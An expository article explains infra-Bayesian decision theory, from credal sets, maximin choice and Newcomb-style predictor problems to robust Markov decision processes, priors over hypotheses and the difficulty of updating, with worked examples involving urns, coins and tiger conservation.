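# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: worst-case choice over convex sets of environments, and the infinite utility of an empty set

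## The problems the theory was built to solve

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how an agent should act in a world it cannot describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) set it out in a series of online posts that began in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The work is part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A Bayesian agent, the usual model in this area, assigns a probability to each possible world and picks the course of action with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of possible worlds, assigns no probabilities within a set, and picks the course of action whose worst result within the set is best.

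Kosoy and Appel wanted to address two problems. The real world is too complicated for an agent inside it to describe in full, and some worlds contain predictors that act on what they predict the agent will do.

### Agents, environments and expected utility

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing what follows. At each time-step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the action just taken. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of each history. A utility function assigns a number to each history, and the expected utility of a policy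 in an environment is the average of those numbers, weighted by the histories' probabilities.

Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) describes a bird that steps on levers, some of which release seeds more often than others. A simplified version has two levers and two time-steps, with utility equal to the share of steps that yield seeds. In environment A, Lever 1 works with probability 0.6 and Lever 2 with probability 0.3. A bird that steps on Lever 1 twice has an expected utility of 0.6. A bird that starts on Lever 1 but switches if no seeds come gets seeds twice with probability 0.36, once with probability 0.24 + 0.12, and never with probability 0.28. Its expected utility is 0.54, so a bird that knew it was in A would stay on Lever 1.

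Suppose there is a second possible environment, B, in which the two levers are swapped. A Bayesian bird needs a prior, a probability for each environment before it has seen anything. In this example, it gives each environment a probability of one half.

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 twice | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.4500 |
| Start on Lever 1, switch if it fails | 0.540 | 0.405 | 0.4725 |

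Switching is now the better choice because the first step gives information about which lever is the good one. In Gelb's treatment, the interaction runs forever and later steps get less weight so that the total stays finite, but the elements are the same.

### Worlds larger than the agent

The calculation assumed that either A or B is true. Realizability is the more general assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a nonzero prior probability. Bayesian learning works well under realizability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins showing that the agent's predictions converge to the truth as long as it keeps to its policy.

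Without realizability, the results range from tolerable to bad, and Gelb shows both with a coin. An observer assumes that the flips are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand. By Laplace's rule, the observer's probability of heads on the next flip is then heads so far plus one, divided by flips so far plus two. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles near one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the observer gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next run. The prediction takes roughly a third of the new run to return to one half, and since the runs keep doubling, the periods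 of error get longer without limit.

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gave two reasons for thinking that a designer cannot choose a set of hypotheses rich enough to include an exact description of the world. The first is that an agent has to be able to calculate with its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent as a whole. The world contains the agent, and may contain more complex agents, so an exact description of it would require too much computation. The second is a paradox of self-reference, since an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what it was about to do and then do the opposite. Kosoy calls the result a "dogmatic belief". Because every hypothesis a Bayesian agent holds is easy to compute, the agent assigns probability one to the world being easy to compute, and no observation can change that.

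A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner need not be able to simulate something in order to learn it. In the reader's example, an unknown function labels networks with either the size of the largest group of points all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either in general. Yet one query identifies the function, because a network in which every point is linked to every other is labeled with its number of points in the first case and with 1 in the second. The example is sound and shows that hard-to-compute hypotheses can be easy to tell apart. A reply under the post calls it mostly immaterial, because nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the purpose at hand. Even in the reader's example, a learner that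 has identified the function still cannot work out the label of the next large network.

### Sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Appel drop the requirement that each hypothesis describe the world completely. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd ones. Its hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits may follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the true distribution.

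The agent's ignorance about the odd bits is Knightian uncertainty, which means the agent assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. The set is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it contains its own boundary. For a single event, such as rain tomorrow, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

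Filan asked why a Bayesian could not put a prior over the members of the set. Kosoy answered that averaging many distributions gives a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. The agent would again be claiming knowledge it lacks. An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but its prior is over hypotheses, each of which is a set.

Sets of probabilities are much older than this theory. Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the version closest to this theory's back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who from the 1970s represented a state of belief by a convex, non-empty set of probability functions. Levi held that a person can see clearly that the evidence supports no exact number, and that naming one would be arbitrary. He wanted the set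 to be convex because someone torn between two distributions should keep every weighted average of them open as a possible compromise. The Encyclopedia finds this argument less than clear. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a full statistical theory on such ideas and gave the field its usual name.

The worst-case rule has its best-known foundation in economics. In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) considered a person's preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of nature. They proved that these preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some non-empty, closed, convex set of priors. Most of the axioms, such as transitivity and continuity, are familiar, but two are distinctive. Uncertainty aversion requires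 that someone indifferent between two acts rank any mixture of them at least as high as either one. Certainty-independence requires that mixing both acts with the same sure outcome leave their order unchanged, whereas ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any act.

Gelb's post illustrates the use of these sets with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who knows the answers and can foresee how an opponent would reply, picks which question to ask. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's pick. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question he gives at least one answer a probability of one half or more, so a bet appears to be worth at least 5 cents.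 But Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other cases Omega asks a question he gets wrong, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every distribution that makes the four combinations equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega picks. Any bets she might place have an expected loss under at least one of these distributions, while declining gives zero under all of them, so she declines. Gelb calls Bob's predicament a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but Bob wins one round in four and is certain to be ruined only over a long series. The argument also assumes that Omega can foresee the reply. If Ingrid had a private coin, she could answer at random, be right half the time and expect to gain 5 cents. Kosoy and Appel exclude this by working with deterministic policies,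 partly because they do not want to assume random bits that nothing else in the world can ever read.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous puzzle about predictors, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor called Omega has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. In the version that matters most here, Omega is never wrong, so an agent who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1 million and an agent who takes both leaves with $1,000. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the puzzle as a conflict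 between the principle of taking the option that is better whatever the boxes contain and the principle of taking the option with the higher expected utility.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. An agent who follows the theory therefore takes both.

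Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome one can expect given that one performs them. Its followers take one box, because doing so is conclusive evidence that the million is there and taking both shows that it is not.

Updateless decision theory ranks whole policies as an agent would before observing anything, and it counts the consequences of others predicting the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box earns the million dollars, so an agent following the theory takes one box.

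The last two theories agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on a game called counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. As Kosoy worked it out for Filan, an agent with a policy of paying expects $500,000 minus $50, and an agent with a policy of refusing expects nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying only loses the agent $100. An agent that follows updateless decision theory still pays at that point, while agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse, even though they would gladly have bound themselves to pay before the flip.

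Kosoy objected that nobody had given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical form. The standard framework makes this difficult because an environment, as defined above, responds to actions the agent has taken, while Omega responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Decision problems of this kind are called Newcombian. Aryal and colleagues point out that learning agents that estimate the value of each action may never settle on the best policy in such problems.

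Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of the realizability problem. Gelb explains why with the example of Omega, a predictor that can model Bob exactly. If Bob could also model Omega exactly, his model would have to include Omega's model of him, giving him a complete model of himself, which is impossible. So a predicted agent can never have an exact hypothesis of a world that contains its predictor. On this view, a theory of how to act in worlds too large to describe ought to handle Newcomb's problem as well. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves all such paradoxes, "or at least a very large class" of them, though there are exceptions.

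### Where the framework came from

Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that had long written about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. The project began as a plan to tidy her scattered posts on "incomplete models", hypotheses that describe only part of the world. This exposed mathematical faults, and five months of joint work followed. By Appel's account, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while he fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up.

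Her main claim to novelty is the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and has to learn as it goes. To make the connection work, she and Appel had to generalise the credal set, because updating each of its members separately can lead an agent to abandon its earlier plan. She also presents the application to Newcombian problems as new. She does not claim to have invented worst-case reasoning over sets of probabilities, and told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she started.

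The 2020 posts are hard to read. According to a note at the top of the first one, the series uses obsolete notation but still contains some results found nowhere else, and the recommended starting point is now Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). Gelb's five parts run from the motivation for the theory to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues describe their 2026 program, which handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, as the first proof-of-concept implementation.

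## Choosing the policy with the best worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent scores each policy by its lower expectation, the smallest expected utility that the policy has in any environment of the set. It then follows the policy with the highest score. If 𝓔 is the set of environments and E(U; π, e) is the expected utility of policy π in environment e, the rule is:

chosen policy = argmax over π of ( min over e in 𝓔 of E(U; π, e) )

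Here "argmax" means the policy that maximizes the quantity in brackets. The rule is usually called maximin. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy compared it to imagining an adversary who selects a distribution from the set. She and Appel call this adversary Murphy, after Murphy's law, but the name stands only for the minimum in the formula, and the rule does not assume that the world is hostile. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation and may be much higher.

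### A bet on a colored ball

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the chance of drawing red lies between 0.2 and 0.6. It can bet on red, bet on black, or decline. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0, and declining pays 0.45.

| Policy | Chance of red 0.2 | Chance of red 0.4 | Chance of red 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
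| Bet on black | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Decline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Declining has the best worst case, so the agent declines. A Bayesian who puts the chance of red at 0.4 expects 0.6 from a bet on black and takes it. No prior would lead a Bayesian to decline, because either red or black always has a probability of at least one half, as with the two answers in Bob's bets against Omega. A bet on that color is worth at least 0.5.

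The two bets have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range. This is possible because the formula fixes the policy before taking the minimum, so it evaluates each policy in the environment that is worst for it. The order matters because an agent that learned the exact chance of red before betting could always find a bet worth at least 0.5, whereas the maximin agent can guarantee only 0.45.

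The agent can try to guarantee 0.5 by letting a fair coin choose the color, much as a coin helped in the game with Omega. Its policy must be deterministic, so it can't use a private coin, but it can use one that is part of the world. Flipping that coin is an action, the result is an observation, and the hypothesis has to cover how the coin relates to the ball. If every environment in the set has a fair coin that is independent of the draw, betting by the coin is worth 0.5, which beats declining. If the set also includes an environment where red and black are equally likely and the coin always picks the wrong color, the worst case is zero.

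Maximin takes the minimum over expected utilities, each of which is already an average over outcomes. A rule based on the worst possible outcome would instead score both bets at zero, since either can lose, and would prefer declining even if it were worth only 0.01. Under maximin, the agent bets on black whenever declining is worth less than 0.4. Similarly, if a fatal accident has a probability of at most one in a million in every environment in the set, it has at most that weight in each expected utility, and the agent does not give up everything else to avoid it.

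### Why the sets may as well be convex

Credal sets are closed and convex. Levi's reasons for wanting convexity were open to question, but there is a simpler reason when an agent uses maximin, since requiring convexity doesn't change what the agent chooses.

Suppose the agent knew that the chance of red was either exactly 0.2 or exactly 0.6. This set is not convex. Its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members, is the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6. For any fixed policy, the expected utility of a weighted average of two distributions is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Each policy therefore has the same worst case over the hull as over the original pair, and the worst cases in the table stay at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45.

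Closing the set does not change the scores either. If the chance of red lay strictly between 0.2 and 0.6, a bet on black would be worth more than 0.4, but its value could be arbitrarily close to 0.4. Adding the endpoints makes 0.4 an actual minimum. Convexity also simplifies computation, because if a credal set has finitely many corners, expected utility reaches its minimum at one of them, and a program needs to check only those.

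The argument needs care when a set contains environments and not single distributions, because there are two ways to average environments. Suppose one coin always lands heads and another always lands tails. One way is to pick a coin at random, with equal chances, and flip it twice, which gives either two heads or two tails, each with probability 0.5. The other is to average the two transition kernels, the rules that give the probabilities of the next result. The averaged kernel describes a fair coin, which behaves like neither of the originals and gives two heads with probability 0.25.

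Of the two kinds of average, only a random choice between environments preserves the minimum. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the two flips match. It is worth 1 with the always-heads coin, 1 with the always-tails coin, and 1 if one of these coins is chosen at random and used for both flips, but only 0.5 with the averaged kernel. Filling out the set by averaging kernels would therefore add environments worse than every original member.

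A mixture of environments therefore means a single random choice at the start that then stays fixed. The mixture is itself an environment, and its kernel depends on the history. It gives heads probability 1/2 before any flips and probability 1 after one head, because only the always-heads coin could have produced that result. In general, the mixture weights each component by its initial probability times the probability that component assigned to the observations so far.

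### Different sets, same choices

Two different sets of environments can be equivalent for every decision, which is another defect of using such sets as hypotheses. Suppose the agent takes one action, 0 or 1, and then sees one outcome, also 0 or 1. There are then four deterministic environments.

| Environment | Outcome after action 0 | Outcome after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
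| Same | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite | 1 | 0 |

Adding Same to a set that contains only Always 0 and Always 1 cannot change any lower expectation. If the agent's policy is to take action 0, Same produces exactly what Always 0 produces, and if the policy is to take action 1, Same produces exactly what Always 1 produces. Kosoy and Appel call Same a "chameleon environment" because under any policy it matches an environment already in the set.

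The set containing Same and Opposite also allows either outcome after either action, so it is equivalent to the set containing Always 0 and Always 1. A maximin agent has no reason to treat the two sets differently, even though the action determines the outcome in the first and makes no difference to it in the second. In both cases, the agent doesn't know which outcome will follow the action it takes.

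This equivalence depends on policies being deterministic. Suppose utility is 1 when the outcome differs from the action and 0 otherwise, and an agent chooses its action by flipping a private fair coin. Its expected utility is 0.5 in both Always 0 and Always 1 but 0 in Same, so adding Same would lower its worst case from 0.5 to 0.

To remove the redundancy, Kosoy and Appel replace the set of environments with a map. For each policy, the map gives the set of probability distributions over histories that the policy might lead to:

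Θ(π) = closed convex hull of the distributions over histories that π produces in the members of 𝓔

They call such a map a belief function. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a later post by Gelb, calls it a crisp causal law when it comes from a set of environments. "Crisp" means that the sets contain ordinary probability distributions. The decision rule becomes:

chosen policy = argmax over π of ( min over m in Θ(π) of m(U) )

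where m(U) is the expected utility under the distribution m. In the example, the map sends "take action 0" to all distributions over the histories (0, 0) and (0, 1), and "take action 1" to all distributions over (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both of the two-member sets above yield this same map.

We can also recover a set of environments from the map by collecting every environment that, under every policy, produces a distribution the map allows for that policy. This is the largest set of environments that yields the map, and it includes all the chameleons. In the example, it contains all four deterministic environments and every mixture of them. Some belief functions do not come from any set of environments, and these matter for predictors, whose behavior can depend on the agent's whole policy.

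### Choosing a distribution at every step

So far, a hypothesis has been one large set of environments, each a complete rule for responding to every possible history. Such a hypothesis is hard to write down or calculate with for anything longer than a few steps. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the same difficulty by using a Markov decision process. In this model, the world is always in one of several states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

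Gelb's post generalizes this model by giving each state and action a credal set of next-state distributions in place of a single distribution. The result is a crisp supra-MDP. ("Supra" refers to the largest value in a set. Gelb measures losses, for which the worst case is a maximum. With utilities it is a minimum.)

Her example is a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct, and extinction is permanent. Each year, a conservation group can either manage the population by working against poachers or do nothing and spend the money elsewhere. If it manages the population, the tigers die out within the year with probability 0.06. If it does nothing, the risk depends on how well connected the tiger subpopulations are, which is difficult to measure and changes over time. The group's best estimate of the risk is 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%. The group believes that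 connectivity lies between these levels, so it allows the risk to be anything from 0.08 to 0.2.

A copolicy is the world's counterpart to the agent's policy. At each step, it selects one distribution from a credal set. The set depends only on the current state and action, but the selection may depend on the entire history. When the agent observes the state directly, every copolicy is an environment, so the supra-MDP represents the set of all these environments.

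Letting the copolicy choose anew at every step makes the hypothesis weaker than it may appear. Suppose the agent in the urn example draws twice, replacing the ball in between, and a bet pays 1 if the colors match. If the chance of red is a fixed number between 0.2 and 0.6, the bet is worth at least 0.5, and it reaches that minimum when the chance is 0.5. If a copolicy can instead choose the chance separately for each draw, the worst one sets it to 0.6 for the first draw, then to 0.2 if that ball was red and to 0.6 if it was black. A match then has probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28.

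The difference grows over a long series of draws. If the chance is fixed, the agent can estimate it from past draws and bet accordingly. If the chance can move anywhere in the range at each draw, past results don't help the agent predict the next one, and it can rely only on the range.

### Working backward from the last step

A supra-MDP with a fixed number of steps has an efficient solution, provided that there is an efficient way to find the minimum over each credal set. The method is to start at the end and work back. Write r(s, a) for the utility that the agent receives at a step when it takes action a in state s, T(s, a) for the credal set of next-state distributions, and Vₙ(s) for the best guaranteed utility from step n onward. Then:

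Vₙ(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + min over θ in T(s, a) of the average of Vₙ₊₁(s′) under θ )

The recursion needs a starting value for each state after the last step. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* omits the term r(s, a) from the recursion at every step but the last, so the printed version fits only problems in which just the final step counts. If every step contributes utility, the recursion must include r(s, a) at every step.

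For a two-year example with the tigers, suppose a year that begins with living tigers has utility 1 if the group does nothing and 0.8 if it pays for management. Having living tigers after the second year adds another 1. Once the tigers are extinct, everything has utility 0. The worst distribution for doing nothing is then always the one with an extinction risk of 0.2.

| Year | Action | Calculation | Guaranteed utility |
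|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Manage | 0.8 + 0.94 × 1 | 1.740 |
| 2 | Do nothing | 1 + 0.80 × 1 | 1.800 |
| 1 | Manage | 0.8 + 0.94 × 1.8 | 2.492 |
| 1 | Do nothing | 1 + 0.80 × 1.8 | 2.440 |

In the second year, doing nothing has the better guarantee, so living tigers at the start of that year are worth 1.8. The group uses this value to evaluate the first year, when it has more to lose from an extinction, and finds that managing has the better guarantee. The best policy is to manage in the first year and do nothing in the second. Planners who assumed a risk of 0.14, the middle of the range, would do nothing in both years. They would value doing nothing in the first year at 1 + 0.86 × 1.86, or about 2.600, and managing at 0.8 + 0.94 × 1.86, or about 2.548.

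With only two states, the worst member of the credal set is obvious. In larger problems, the worst member depends on how good the possible next states are, which depends on what the agent will do in them. The recursion therefore calculates the later values first. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. No policy that uses more of the history has a better guarantee, even though copolicies can use the entire history.

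When there is no last step, one usually applies a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes each step count for less than the one before. Appel and Kosoy proved that if there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The proof relies on the fact that an agent with any other policy can switch, at any time, to the policy that is best from its current state without lowering the guarantee. Starting from an optimal policy and repeating the switch produces a policy that acts the same way each time it reaches a given state.

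### What robust decision processes already had

Most of this machinery exists outside the infra-Bayesian literature as robust Markov decision processes. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) describes these as Markov decision processes with an "uncertainty set" around the transition probabilities, and cites Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui for their semantics. In their common form, the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Crisp supra-MDPs meet this condition by construction, and the same backward recursion solves both kinds of model. The two frameworks differ mainly in name when the model is given and the only task is to plan.

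Kosoy and Appel differ more in how they use the model. They treat it as one of several hypotheses and ask how well an agent can do if it must learn which one to act on. They also change what a transition kernel may return. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, when an action departs from the policy that a predictor foresaw, the kernel returns an object called bottom in place of an empty set.

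For learning, it helps to treat a supra-MDP as a zero-sum game. The agent picks an action, a second player picks a distribution from the credal set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. The agent sees the states but not the second player's choices. Results about such games therefore apply to supra-MDPs whose credal sets the agent does not know.

The usual measure is regret, the gap between what the agent gets and the best guarantee available to someone who knew the credal sets. Suppose the process restarts after every H steps and runs for K such episodes, with S states and A actions. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* cites an efficient algorithm by Tian and colleagues whose total regret is at most about H² × (S × A × K²)^(1/3), leaving out constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound to about H × (S³ × A × K)^(1/2). Under both bounds, the average regret per episode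 goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on K is 10,000 in the first bound and 1,000 in the second, but the second bound grows much faster with the number of states. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to the square root of K with only polynomial dependence on H, S and A.

### Leaving out detail without losing the guarantee

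The credal sets in a supra-MDP can come from deliberately discarding detail. Suppose the tigers follow an ordinary Markov decision process whose three states are extinct, extant with 25% connectivity, and extant with 50% connectivity. A planner who cannot measure connectivity merges the two extant states into one. For each action, the merged state's credal set contains the next-state distributions of both original states, re-expressed over the smaller set of states, and all their weighted averages. If doing nothing leads to extinction with probability 0.2 in one original state and 0.08 in the other, the merged state's credal set for doing nothing is the one in Gelb's example.

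The smaller model leaves out how connectivity changes from year to year, but the yearly risk of extinction stays inside the range whatever path connectivity takes. A copolicy can therefore reproduce the real process, so any guarantee calculated in the smaller model also holds in the larger one. A planner who manages for one year and then does nothing is guaranteed an expected utility of at least 2.492, even without knowing anything about how connectivity changes.

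This small example shows how the theory handles worlds too large to describe. The agent uses a model simple enough to calculate with, and the credal sets account for what the model omits. However, a coarse model may guarantee very little. If merging states had produced a range of risks from 0 to 1, the guaranteed minimum for doing nothing would have been useless.

Not every set of environments has the form of a supra-MDP with observed states. The urn with a fixed but unknown chance of red does not, because that chance is set at the start and can't change between draws. Adding hidden states solves this problem by making the chance of red part of a hidden state, so that every draw uses the same chance. A credal set describes the agent's uncertainty about the initial state. Gelb proves that with hidden states, step-by-step models can express every crisp causal law. In her construction, each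 state consists of a whole environment and the history so far, so complete uncertainty about the initial state amounts to complete uncertainty about which environment is true.

### A prior over hypotheses

An agent with a single very broad hypothesis would be helpless. If it thought that anything at all might follow from each of its actions, every policy would have the same dreadful worst case. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this through their prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis i is the set 𝓔ᵢ and has probability wᵢ, the score of a policy is:

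score of π = sum over i of wᵢ × ( min over e in 𝓔ᵢ of E(U; π, e) )

The agent takes the minimum expected utility within each hypothesis, then averages these minimums across hypotheses. The formula reduces to Bayesian expected utility if every hypothesis contains a single environment, and to maximin if there is only one hypothesis.

Suppose the agent with the urn has a second hypothesis, that the chance of red is between 0.1 and 0.3, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half.

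| Policy | Worst case, red 0.2 to 0.6 | Worst case, red 0.1 to 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Bet on black | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Decline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent now bets on black. If it had pooled the two hypotheses into one set, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6, black would have had a worst case of 0.4 and the agent would have declined the bet. So the agent's choice can depend on whether it represents its uncertainty as probabilities over hypotheses or as a range within one hypothesis.

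The hypotheses can also be averaged into a single credal set, whose members each mix one member from every hypothesis according to the prior. If the probability of red is between 0.2 and 0.6 under one hypothesis and between 0.1 and 0.3 under the other, and each has prior weight one half, the mixed probability ranges from 0.15 to 0.45. The worst case is then 0.15 for betting on red and 0.55 for betting on black, as in the table. The two calculations agree because Murphy can choose from each hypothesis separately, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima.

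Some frightening hypotheses don't affect the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does. That hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies depends only on the cases in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

Under a hypothesis of complete ignorance about the urn, the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 1. Both bets then have a worst case of zero, but declining still pays 0.45. If this hypothesis has probability w and the two hypotheses in the table split the remaining 1 − w equally, betting on black scores 0.55 × (1 − w) and declining still scores 0.45. The agent therefore declines once w exceeds about 0.18. A broad hypothesis makes the agent cautious when some action is safe even in that hypothesis's worst case, and how cautious depends on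 the prior. Whether this degree of pessimism is reasonable is disputed.

Because hypotheses are sets, several can be true at once. If the real chance of red is 0.25, it lies in both ranges in the table. Under the first hypothesis, declining guarantees 0.45 a round, and under the second, betting on black guarantees 0.7. An agent that learns successfully should get at least the larger guarantee in the long run.

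*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Gelb, defines regret separately for each hypothesis, as the highest lower expectation that any policy has under that hypothesis minus the lower expectation of the agent's own policy. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies brings all of these regrets to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, which means the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. Gelb proves that if a countable collection is learnable, an agent that chooses the policy with the best score will learn it, provided its prior gives every hypothesis a nonzero probability. The corresponding Bayesian theorem requires realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses, whereas here it only has to lie inside one of the sets.

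The score applies to a complete policy, which the agent chooses before the first observation. Recalculating the score partway through is harder than in the Bayesian case, because the latest observation can have different probabilities in different environments in the set, and the agent has no prior over those environments to update.

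## Updating without abandoning the earlier plan

An agent that has chosen a complete policy could follow it without calculating again, but real agents can't work out a response to every possible history in advance. They need a way to take in an observation and choose again. A Bayesian uses Bayes' rule, which removes the outcomes that the observation excludes and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. The obvious way to extend this to a credal set, called full Bayesian updating or the generalized Bayes rule, is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and then use maximin on the results. Kosoy and Appel rejected this method because it ignores evidence about which member is true and can lead the agent to abandon a good plan.

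### Evidence that separate conditioning ignores

Suppose a credal set contains two distributions, P and Q. A light comes on with probability 0.5 under P and 0.01 under Q. If it comes on, the agent can press a button, which is worth 1 under P and 0 under Q, or leave the button alone, which is worth 0.3 under both. If the light stays off, the agent gets 0.4 in any case. (Averages of P and Q never give a lower minimum, so we can leave them out.)

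| Plan if the light comes on | P | Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.700 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.350 | 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.399 | 0.350 |

The better plan is to press. But if the light comes on and the agent conditions P and Q separately, pressing has a worst case of 0 and not pressing has a worst case of 0.3, so the agent doesn't press. This calculation doesn't account for the light being fifty times more likely under P than under Q.

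More data do not always help. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the two cases. If the agent conditions each case separately, both remain possible after ten heads, and the worst-case chance of guessing the next flip correctly is 0.1 whether the agent guesses heads or tails. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves a general result of this kind for one family of imprecise models, in which the generalized Bayes rule cannot learn from data without prior information, however strong the data are.

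One remedy is to discard members of the set under which the observation was unlikely. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only those under which it was most probable, which Kovach (2021) regards as extreme selection. His alternative, partial Bayesian updating, keeps every member under which the observation's probability passes a threshold, and conditions each of them. Either method could discard Q and restore the plan to press the button. Neither helps when the observation was equally probable under every member, and conditioning each member separately can still overturn the earlier plan in that case.

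### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Kosoy and Appel's example has two environments, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

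| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Match the coin | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this result probability one half, so conditioning each one separately loses no evidence about which is true. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

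With a small change, the agent actively prefers to break its earlier plan. Suppose saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS. Matching the coin is then worth 0.3 there, so always saying "tails" is still the best policy, with a worst case of 0.5. But once the coin lands heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1, while saying "tails" guarantees nothing.

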